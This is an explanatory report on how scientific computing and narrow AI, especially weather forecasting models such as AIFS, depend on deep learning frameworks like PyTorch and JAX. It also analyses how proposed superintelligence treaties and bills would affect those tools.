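# How scientific computing and narrow AI depend on general deep learning frameworks, and what restricting the frameworks would cost

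## What is a deep learning framework, and why do scientists use the ones AI companies build?

A deep learning framework is a software library for computing with large arrays of numbers on specialised chips and for differentiating the result automatically. The two most important are PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and JAX, from Google. Their builders designed them for neural networks, but weather services, biology laboratories, hospitals and physics groups now use them too. As a result, much ordinary science uses the same tools as the companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

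The German weather service (Deutscher Wetterdienst, DWD) and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both use PyTorch. DWD's forecasting model AICON is built with Anemoi, a PyTorch-based toolkit that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) develops with national weather services (*AICON*, 2026). OpenAI trained its language model gpt-oss-120b in PyTorch, which took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

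Both organisations trained a model, meaning they used data to set its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Running the finished model is called inference, and DWD does it each time it produces a forecast. AICON is narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. gpt-oss-120b is general-purpose, but it was not quite at the frontier even in August 2025, when OpenAI put its accuracy close to that of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller models. PyTorch has no separate modes for these categories. Whether a program forecasts rain or works as a chatbot depends on the data, the size of the model and the arrangement of the operations.

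### The four jobs of a framework

A framework mainly does arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A day's hourly temperatures at one station form a one-dimensional tensor, and a weather map is a two-dimensional one. The framework supplies hundreds of ready-made operations on tensors. *Trident* (2026), a paper on launching GPU routines with less overhead, picked 21 as representative of deep learning. They include addition, sorting, matrix multiplication and convolution (sliding a small set of weights along an array and summing the products), and nearly all would be familiar to a physicist.

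Training also needs derivatives. A program computes a loss, one number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and then has to work out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. Frameworks do this by automatic differentiation. The framework records every elementary step as the program runs, then works backwards from the loss, multiplying the derivatives of the steps together by the chain rule. This backward sweep, called backpropagation in the neural network literature, gives the derivative with respect to every parameter, exact up to rounding, and takes a few times as much computation as running the program once. It also needs more memory, because the intermediate values have to stay available until the sweep reaches them. Without it, one could nudge the parameters one at a time and rerun the program, but gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and would need that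 many reruns for a single small improvement. Deriving the formulas by hand is slow and invites mistakes. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) gives a short history of the frameworks, from Torch in 2002 to JAX in 2018, and puts backpropagation at the centre of their design.

Compilation turns the programmer's Python, a slow language, into fast code for an accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. Some early frameworks made users define the whole computation as a graph before running any of it. PyTorch, released in 2016, ran each operation as soon as Python reached it, which made ordinary debugging possible, and Google's older framework TensorFlow adopted this approach in 2019. The drawback is that each operation is sent to the chip separately. PyTorch's newer `torch.compile` function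 and JAX's compiler, XLA, therefore combine many operations into fewer, larger routines.

The remaining job is spreading work over many chips. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would be about 240 years on a single chip. In the simplest scheme, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data, and the chips exchange and average their derivatives before each update. When the model is too big for one chip, the software has to split the model as well. Developers have built add-on libraries for this, such as DeepSpeed, which the company-backed PyTorch Foundation now hosts alongside PyTorch. A scientist with a single GPU doesn't use this part of the framework.

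### One step of a heat equation, one step of a neural network

Suppose a physicist has a metal rod and does not know how well it conducts heat. The temperature *u* along the rod obeys the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x², where *k* is the unknown conductivity (strictly, conductivity divided by heat capacity per unit volume, which this example sets to one). On a grid of points one unit apart, a time step of 0.1 changes each temperature by 0.1 × *k* × (left neighbour − 2 × itself + right neighbour). The rod has three points, and its ends sit in ice at zero degrees. The temperatures start at 0, 10 and 0, and a moment later the thermometers read 2, 6 and 2. The physicist guesses that *k* is 1 and lets PyTorch improve the guess:

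```python
import torch
L = torch.tensor([[-2., 1., 0.], [1., -2., 1.], [0., 1., -2.]])
u = torch.tensor([0., 10., 0.])
measured = torch.tensor([2., 6., 2.])
k = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)

predicted = u + 0.1 * k * (L @ u)
loss = ((predicted - measured) ** 2).sum()
loss.backward()
with torch.no_grad():
    k -= 0.05 * k.grad
```

The `@` sign multiplies a matrix by a vector, which here computes the neighbour differences. The call to `backward` performs the automatic differentiation. The last line moves *k* a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent.

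The neural network below has two inputs, a middle layer of two units and one output. Its `relu` function replaces negative numbers with zero.

```python
W = torch.tensor([[1., 0.], [0.5, -1.]], requires_grad=True)
v = torch.tensor([1., 1.], requires_grad=True)
x = torch.tensor([1., 2.])
target = torch.tensor(3.)

predicted = v @ torch.relu(W @ x)
loss = ((predicted - target) ** 2).sum()
loss.backward()
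with torch.no_grad():
    W -= 0.05 * W.grad
    v -= 0.05 * v.grad
```

One pass through each program gives these numbers:

| Operation | Heat equation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix times vector | `L @ u` = (10, −20, 10) | `W @ x` = (1, −1.5) |
| Pointwise arithmetic | scale by 0.1*k*, add `u`: (1, 8, 1) | `relu`: (1, 0) |
| Product with output weights | none | `v @ (1, 0)` = 1 |
| Subtract the observed value | (−1, 2, −1) | −2 |
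| Square and sum: the loss | 6 | 4 |
| Backward sweep | slope for *k*: −12 | slopes for `v`: (−4, 0); for `W`: (−4, −8) and (0, 0) |
| Update | *k* goes from 1 to 1.6 | `v` = (1.2, 1); `W` = (1.2, 0.4) and (0.5, −1) |
| Loss on the next pass | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Two more passes bring *k* to 1.84 and then 1.936, approaching the true value of 2. From the loss onwards, the two programs differ only in their variable names, and `relu` is the only function in the network that the heat calculation doesn't use. The physicist ends up with one number that has a physical meaning, while the network has six that mean little by themselves.

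The rod is a toy example, and larger simulations resemble neural networks even more. A real simulation takes thousands of time steps, *k* affects every one, and the backward sweep has to pass through them all in reverse, as it would through a network with thousands of layers. On a long rod `L` is almost all zeros, so a programmer would replace it with a convolution whose weights are 1, −2 and 1. Convolution is also a common operation in image-recognition networks.

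### From the Python script to the chip

Once the physicist moves the tensors to a GPU, which takes a few extra words of code, the expression `L @ u` passes through several layers of software. PyTorch's Python layer passes it to compiled C++ code, which uses the type and location of the data to pick a kernel, a low-level routine for one particular kind of chip. On NVIDIA hardware, the kernels for matrix products and convolutions mostly come from NVIDIA's own CUDA libraries, and a driver passes them to the chip. Papka, in *Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer*, lists the files that PyTorch loaded on Polaris, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory. They include PyTorch's Python bridge, its CUDA component, and two NVIDIA libraries, cuDNN for neural network operations and cuSPARSELt for matrices that are mostly zeros.

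JAX instead traces the Python function once to record its operations, then passes the whole list to XLA, which generates code for a GPU or a TPU and can still call the vendor's libraries. Developers can also write their own kernels. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with hand-tuned kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs.

The lower layers can change while the upper ones stay much the same. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes training large language models with PyTorch on three public supercomputers meant for physics, chemistry and climate research. Perlmutter in Berkeley and Alps in Switzerland have NVIDIA chips, while Frontier at Oak Ridge has AMD chips. On Frontier, AMD's ROCm replaced CUDA, and AMD's RCCL replaced NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between chips.

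### Why scientists took them up

Many of the features that attract scientists to these frameworks have nothing to do with neural networks. *An introduction to the JAX scientific ecosystem* (SciPy, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk, describes an effort to build an "autodifferentiable GPU-capable SciPy". SciPy is the standard Python library for numerical methods. The abstract gives the example of biochemical reactions, in which some chemicals react far faster than others. A solver that can handle this needs a table of derivatives, which JAX produces from the reaction code.

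*Beyond backpropagation* (Kilaru, Shi and Lin, 2025) describes a harder case. Shi and Lin train neural networks to solve equations that contain fourth or higher derivatives, and repeating the ordinary backward sweep for each order makes the amount of computation grow exponentially. JAX has another mode of differentiation, which carries a Taylor series forward through the program in one pass. With it they solved an equation in a million dimensions in eight minutes on one NVIDIA A100, more than a thousand times faster than the baseline methods. The article appeared on Google's developer blog and was co-written by a Google product manager, so its praise for JAX over rival frameworks deserves some skepticism. The method won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

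The frameworks also let scientists run programs on GPUs without writing GPU code. The rod program contains no CUDA, and a group that moves from an NVIDIA machine to an AMD one can keep most of its Python. Scientists who use the same framework can also share maintenance and skills. DWD gave up its own machine learning code in June 2024 and joined the Anemoi project, as Prill (2025) told an ECMWF workshop. A doctoral student who learned PyTorch on images can work on forecasts the next month.

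The frameworks don't suit scientific simulation perfectly, though. Holl and Thuerey (2024), in *ΦML*, point out that simulations often need 64-bit precision and that each point usually interacts only with its neighbours, which produces sparse matrices that some frameworks lack solvers for. They still chose to build on the frameworks, writing a library that runs on top of JAX, PyTorch or TensorFlow and fills the gaps. The library also runs on NumPy, the basic Python array library, but NumPy has neither GPU support nor automatic differentiation.

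### How much science runs on them

No one has counted directly. The available figures come from computing centres, software registries and publications, and each leaves something out.

Computing centres come closest, because they can log what users load. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley serves more than 10,000 researchers for the US Department of Energy. *AI Software Usage at NERSC* (Farrell, Subramanian and Bhimji, 2024) reports more than 1,000 separate PyTorch users between May and November 2024, twice as many as for TensorFlow. The number of users of such libraries had grown more than thirtyfold since 2017. An older NERSC workload analysis found that machine learning libraries accounted for less than 0.3% of the centre's work that year. In a survey with just over 200 replies, 37% said they had AI in production for science. People who use AI are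 presumably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the logs are better evidence.

More recently, *Inside NERSC at Berkeley Lab* (Wolf, 2026) reports that about 32% of NERSC projects now have the word "learning" in their description, up from 4% in 2018. Descriptions only state what projects plan to do, and Wolf writes for a company that sells software to the centre, but these caveats are unlikely to account for such a large increase.

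The pattern is similar on Polaris. Papka, Vishwanath and Simini (2025) analysed logs that captured nearly every Python job from September 2024 to April 2025, and their counts add up to about 270 PyTorch users and 115 TensorFlow users. Such counts show who loaded a library but not how long it ran, and widely used software can take up little computing time. In NERSC's older analysis, Python appeared in a quarter of the jobs but only 4.2% of the computing time. A study of Python also leaves out simulations in Fortran or C++, which remain a large part of what supercomputers do.

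Software registries give larger but less informative counts. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) found 12,864 projects that depend on PyTorch, but cautions that many are not scientific. Publication counts cover science but seldom record which software was used. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up by more than a quarter in a year. Some of those papers used methods that need no deep learning framework, and others only mention AI.

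*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish papers that use foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks, from papers that only mention them. It classifies the sentences in which more than half a million papers cite 1,629 of these models. By 2024 about 1.5% of all publications had used or customised one, up from 0.06% in 2016. Counting every citation as use would have overstated adoption by 160%. Scientists mostly chose small models, with nearly three-quarters under a billion parameters in 2024. Since 2019, 78% of the models they chose have been open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters.

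The 1.5% figure greatly understates dependence on frameworks. It leaves out every narrow model that a laboratory trained from scratch, and the survey found that such models made up most uses at NERSC. It also leaves out programs like the rod example, which contain no pretrained model.

Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, searched four open-access publishers for terms such as "deep learning" and "Hugging Face" (a website that hosts models) and kept 6,956 natural science papers that other work had cited at least once. They used a language model to classify the papers. It classified 4,656 as using deep learning and 1,833 of those, or 39%, as reusing a pretrained model. Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology had the most, with 888 papers.

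The 39% is a share of deep learning papers, not of all scientific papers. It may also be too high, because "pre-trained model" was one of the search terms. The authors checked the language model against only 20 hand-labelled responses while they tuned its instructions, and the citation rule excludes many recent papers. I trust the order of the results more than the exact figures.

Of the 1,833 papers, 1,329 reused a model by adapting it to a different task, which is 72.5% (printed as 70.29% in the paper). Another 318 moved a model to a different computing framework, and 50 rebuilt one from its published description. Adapting a model usually means training it further on new data, which requires automatic differentiation. Most of these scientists would therefore need a framework's training functions even if someone else had already trained the original model, so restricting them to software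 that only runs finished models would not meet their needs.

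## What would an AI prohibition permit, and which tools would it reach?

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence mainly restrict training, and scientists who adapt a pretrained model need a framework for training. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's fifteen articles, with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political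 will for this does not exist yet. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced two bills that overlap with the draft, and there is also a British bill.

### What the MIRI draft permits

The draft sorts training runs by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and the draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the upper threshold. The limit on further training is 10²³ for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, which would apply to scientists who adapt someone else's older model.

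Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a tumour-outlining model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, about five weeks' work for 16 H100s. It reports the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical authority, and submits all its training code. It also gives the body's staff supervised access to all the training data, including patient scans, with safeguards against copying. Inspectors representing the United States and China visit the facility to check that the code uses only approved techniques. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and training starts only after both approve in writing. The body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

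Article IV lets the authority authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception can create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band, or allow a run above 10²⁴ under supervision. But the hospitals have no right to an exception, and either the United States or China can veto one. If the director-general sees a security risk, he or she can also lower the limits at once, for thirty days, before the two governments have to agree.

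Article VIII, on research, is more permissive. It restricts only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification of the treaty. Application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive abilities is "permitted and encouraged", and the examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling. The intention to spare narrow AI therefore appears in the treaty's rules as well as its preamble.

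The two articles conflict somewhat, though, because Article VIII permits research based on its purpose, while Article IV regulates training by the number of operations, regardless of purpose. A climate group could freely study new emulators (trained models that imitate a simulation with less computation), but would still be subject to inspection once a training run passed 10²² FLOP. The definitions add a harsh presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, even if the model only forecasts rain.

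Ordinary numerical simulation falls outside the training rules. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and it explains parameters in terms of neural networks, so the physicist with the metal rod is not training anything under this definition. The definition of AI is much looser and includes systems that can learn from experience. Scher and colleagues admit that it may be too broad and that it should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

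### The clauses that reach shared tools

Articles II to XV contain the draft's definitions and rules. None of them names PyTorch, JAX or any other framework, but several would limit what people can do with one.

The whitelist is the most direct. Above 10²² FLOP, a run may use only techniques on a list that the authority maintains. The draft does not include the list, but its definition of the methods behind frontier models suggests it would have to cover architectures, optimisers (rules for updating parameters, such as gradient descent), data preparation and strategies for splitting work among chips. A weather group that invented a new kind of network layer could test it in small runs, but would have to wait for the authority to add it to the list before using it in a large one.

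Article VIII also restricts some research that improves the tools. It covers distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, better AI chips and ways of making them, and training methods that greatly reduce the computation general-purpose AI needs. A division of the authority would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy law and old US controls on cryptography as precedents.

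The training library DeepSpeed is a borderline case. It already exists, so a restriction on research would not remove it, but a new version that trained well over slow links between distant sites would probably fall under the article. A faster kernel for matrix multiplication is harder to classify. It makes both chatbots and weather models cheaper, and the draft covers only improvements that "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically" cut its cost. The authority would have to decide whether the kernel meets either threshold.

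The draft forbids governments to help banned research in any way, including by "providing controlled tools or chips", but it does not define a controlled tool. The term may cover only equipment that other articles already control, such as chipmaking machines. If it includes software, the people who maintain PyTorch might have to find out who downloads it. The only example in the commentary is a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Because the example concerns chips, it supports the narrower reading, but it does not settle the matter.

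Under Article VII, which covers chips in use, the authority may restrict the numerical precision of monitored chips to distinguish AI from other work. This is technically sound because neural networks train well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many simulations need 64, and an H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed. Chips that could only do 64-bit arithmetic would be poorly suited to training a large language model but could still run a conventional climate simulation. A climate emulator, however, is a neural network, so it would count as AI under this restriction. The article also allows limits on chip speed, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

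Precision also affects the FLOP count. The draft counts either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It gives no conversion rule, but its measure of chip capacity weights each operation by the bit length of the numbers. If the same weighting applies here, one 64-bit operation equals four 16-bit ones, and a physics group that trained a network entirely in 64-bit arithmetic would need approval after 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of the nominal threshold.

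Finally, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility with continuous on-site verification. The draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example, so the rule would cover Perlmutter and Frontier whatever they were computing. If the authority could not verify what a site's AI chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off. However, the draft allows verification methods to vary with how sensitive a site is and how likely it is to be used for AI.

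Scher and colleagues go beyond limits on scale because, by an estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without telling anybody. If governments limited only compute, they would have to keep lowering the limit for it to remain effective. That would eventually bring ordinary computers under surveillance, which Scher and colleagues also want to avoid.

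Scher and colleagues call research restrictions normally a bad idea, but they hope this one can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if it has to be "somewhat broad within AI". What that would protect depends on whether scientific machine learning counts as AI. The German forecasting model AICON is a trained neural network, which makes it AI under the draft's own definitions, so damage to it would not strictly contradict the hope. On a stricter interpretation, weather forecasting, medicine and physics should hardly suffer. This interpretation agrees better with the list of encouraged research, and it is the one worth testing. The hope concerns only the research restriction. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement as a whole gives up beneficial AI capabilities and imposes costs on industry.

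### The bills in Congress and in Britain

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. This threshold is ten times MIRI's upper limit. The pause would not cover gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with half the threshold amount. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

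Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance over a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could disempower humanity. The first part also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A model that only forecasts weather is not broad enough to meet the first part, however well it forecasts. The summary contains no exemption for narrow, scientific or medical systems, though a page of bullet points may leave out exemptions that the bill contains. Narrow models would rarely need an exemption from the pause anyway, since it applies only at 10²⁵ operations or more.

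Another prohibition in the bill is harder to confine to general-purpose AI. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, as Del Schlangen noted in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. His main objection is that the bill's sponsors attribute such abilities to today's models, so it would outlaw AI that is already in use. He also objects that its criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

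The clause creates a smaller difficulty for science. A model that designs better chips or tunes kernels does one kind of task but could still greatly accelerate AI research. Whether that makes it a forbidden precursor would depend on how a court or the new department read "greatly". The frameworks appear to fall outside the clause, which concerns AI systems. PyTorch has probably accelerated AI research as much as any other software, but it is not an AI system in any usual sense.

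Supporters accept a broad ban because they think the danger is extreme. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. An OpenAI safety researcher also endorsed the bill. On the day the bill appeared, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should act without waiting for another warning.

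Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to succeed in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill might leave out the 10²⁵ pause. But when an interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar referred back to the September bill.

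Sanders had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling. This second test does not mention AI, so a new national supercomputer of that size would meet it even if it ran only Fortran simulations. The bill has no exemption for scientific computing. Existing machines could keep running but not be upgraded. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable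 laws.

In his office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI and needs time for public debate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York adds that data centers raise electricity bills in communities across the country. In the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, a director of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, predicts that a moratorium would slow critical services, raise costs for families and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs.

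The British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the bill and its American counterpart to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Four levels of restriction

Neither MIRI's rules nor the data center bill names a deep learning framework, and neither does the sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill. These proposals restrict models, chips, buildings and research. A government could go further and restrict the shared software itself, and the harm would depend heavily on how strict the restrictions were. The table defines four levels of restriction and shows how each would affect a weather service that uses PyTorch, as Germany's does.

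| Level | Definition | Effect on the weather service |
|---|---|---|
| Scale limit | A restriction on training compute or chip clusters that leaves the frameworks free to use | It trains and forecasts as before, unless a training run or a cluster is too large |
| Component control | A restriction on particular parts of a framework, such as libraries for training across many machines | It keeps PyTorch, but may need a licence to spread one model over many machines |
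| Development freeze | Existing framework versions stay legal, and work on new ones is restricted | It keeps its current version, but may find no kernels for the next generation of chips |
| Framework ban | Using or distributing a framework is forbidden or needs a licence | It may need a licence even to run its finished model in PyTorch |

The data center bill limits scale by regulating buildings. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also limits scale, but the act's permanent ban on superintelligence, like the British ban, restricts what a system can do. On its own, such a ban affects no tools, but it is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate by capability, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Other governments that ban superintelligence would face the same problem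 and would probably want a scale limit as well.

MIRI's draft limits the scale of training and, to some extent, controls the components used. The whitelist governs which techniques a large run may use, and the research clauses discourage better software for training across distant sites. Neither makes it illegal to possess a software library. A scientist could keep using today's DeepSpeed in a monitored facility, though the authority would have to approve its methods for any run above 10²² FLOP.

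If the authority interpreted the research clauses strictly, the draft would also come close to freezing development for one group of users. PyTorch's developers spend part of their time making it cheaper to train very large models, and that work could become restricted research. Bug fixes and new operations for physicists would remain legal. But the same people maintain the same code for both groups, so a company might cut its whole framework team if the work that serves its own models became illegal.

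None of these proposals contains a full development freeze or a framework ban. MIRI's draft contains pieces of component control but no list of controlled software. These stricter levels are still worth considering because the computation that training needs falls threefold each year. If research restrictions failed to stop that fall, dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for inspectors to find, and a government that still wanted to prevent such training might try to control the software.

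## How do weather and climate models depend on the frameworks?

A weather service that lost PyTorch could still forecast with numerical simulation, the older method, which needs no deep learning framework. The big forecasting centres still rely on simulation, but since 2025 the European and American centres have also run learned models. These models need a framework, and they now score better than the simulations on most standard measures.

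### How a conventional forecast works

A simulation of tomorrow's weather has to start from today's weather, over the whole globe and at every height. Weather stations, satellites and aircraft observe only part of that. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by data assimilation, which combines the observations with the previous forecast to produce a best estimate called the analysis. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, uses a method called 4D-Var, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

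For one temperature at one place, 4D-Var looks for the starting value *x* that makes this sum smallest:

J(x) = (x − b)² / σ_b² + (m(x) − y)² / σ_o²

Here *b* is the value from the previous forecast, and *y* is an observation from a few hours later. The function *m* is the simulation, which carries *x* forward to the time of the observation, and the two σ's are the typical errors of the forecast and the instrument. Suppose the previous forecast gave 10 degrees with a typical error of 1, and the simulation halves the temperature over six hours. A thermometer then reads 6 degrees, with a typical error of 0.5. The sum is (x − 10)² + (x − 12)², which is smallest at 11, so the later reading has raised the estimate of the starting temperature from 10 degrees to 11.

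A real analysis has hundreds of millions of unknowns instead of one, and finding the minimum takes the derivative of J with respect to each of them, through every step of the simulation. This is the same calculation as backpropagation. Before deep learning frameworks existed, programmers at weather centres did it by writing a second program, called the adjoint, that runs the derivatives of the simulation backwards. ECMWF put 4D-Var into daily use in 1997. This makes more work for its programmers, who have to update the adjoint whenever they change the simulation.

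Once the analysis is ready, ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) runs the simulation. It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide and solves the equations for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture one time step at a time. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence smaller than a cell. Most of the code is Fortran, and a forecast uses roughly a thousand ordinary processors. The centre also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points and approximations, to show how uncertain the outlook is.

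### AIFS, the European centre's learned model

The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) replaces the simulation with a neural network. It takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. The software feeds each prediction back in as input for the next, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

AIFS has three parts (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*). An encoder condenses the weather at 542,080 grid points, about 31 km apart, onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points. A processor then moves information around the globe. It is a 16-layer transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, in which each point draws on a window of other points along nearby bands of latitude. A decoder spreads the result back over the fine grid. Lang and colleagues built the model in PyTorch, with an add-on library for networks on irregular grids,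 and developed the Anemoi toolkit alongside it.

The training data come from the physics model. ECMWF produces a consistent record, called a reanalysis, by running one fixed version of its data assimilation software over decades of old observations. The current reanalysis is ERA5. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), the version of AIFS that became operational first trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, predicting six hours ahead. It then trained on the centre's own operational analyses for 2016 to 2022, with forecasts that gradually lengthened to three days. Training on a three-day forecast requires differentiating the error at each stage back through up to twelve applications of the network. PyTorch computes these derivatives automatically, so nobody at ECMWF had to write an adjoint for AIFS.

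The model is too large to train on a single GPU, so the developers split each copy across four. One of their splitting schemes follows a method that Microsoft's DeepSpeed team published in 2023 for language models with very long inputs. The windowed attention in the processor also follows work on language models, so the weather model uses techniques as well as software from language model development.

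The training is small by the standards of that race. Training the 2024 version took about a week on 64 NVIDIA A100s, which is at most about 10²² operations, close to the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. Training the 2025 version took about three days on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one A100.

ECMWF began running an experimental AIFS in October 2023 and made it operational on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts, followed on 1 July 2025. Version 2 of both became operational on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade of the physics model, according to ECMWF's *Confirmation* to its users. The newest AIFS models are still experimental. One forecasts aerosols and reactive gases, and another, announced on 4 December 2026 in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

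### How much better it is

Lang and colleagues compared AIFS with IFS over 2022 and found that AIFS's errors were about 10% lower through most of the lower atmosphere. At longer ranges, its forecast for a given day was as good as an IFS forecast issued more than 12 hours later. AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but made the storms too weak. It was worse than IFS in the stratosphere and at predicting rain outside the tropics in the first days of a forecast.

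The cyclones are weak partly because the early versions were trained to minimize mean squared error, which penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. If a storm is equally likely to drop 40 mm of rain on either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 mm for both, although one town will get 40 mm and the other none. Over several days, the maps grow smoother as this averaging accumulates.

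The ensemble version is trained on a different score, where lower is better. In essence, the software draws two forecasts, averages their distances from the truth, and subtracts half the distance between them. If the true temperature is 10 degrees, two forecasts of 8 score 2, while a forecast of 8 and one of 12 score zero. When the outcome is uncertain, the score therefore rewards a spread of sharp, distinct forecasts, and training no longer favors blurred ones. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics ensemble for the upper air, though the latter remained better for wind near the ground.

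They also describe two events from April 2025. When Storm Hans hit the southern Alps, gauges recorded as much as 446 mm of rain in a day. Both ensembles warned early of an extreme event but underestimated the rainfall. AIFS, the learned ensemble, underestimated it more, probably because of its coarser grid. In a French heatwave two weeks later, AIFS came closer to the observed temperatures than the physics ensemble. Two cases are weak evidence of average performance, but they match AIFS's general strength in large-scale weather and weakness in local extremes.

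ECMWF (2025) reports that the learned ensemble produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics system and uses about a thousand times less energy. Part of that gain comes from the coarser grid. The computation a simulation needs grows roughly with the cube of its horizontal resolution, because finer cells also require shorter time steps, so a physics model at 31 km would need about a fortieth of the computation of one at 9 km. But it would also forecast worse, whereas AIFS at 31 km beats the 9 km model on most scores. The thousandfold figure is therefore the relevant one for a centre that wants the best large-scale forecast for its electricity bill.

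### GraphCast, its successors and the American models

Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), whose code uses JAX, did much to persuade weather services that learned models were worth having. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model, trained on ERA5, beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast's design, which passes messages between points on a mesh around the globe, was one of the templates for the first AIFS.

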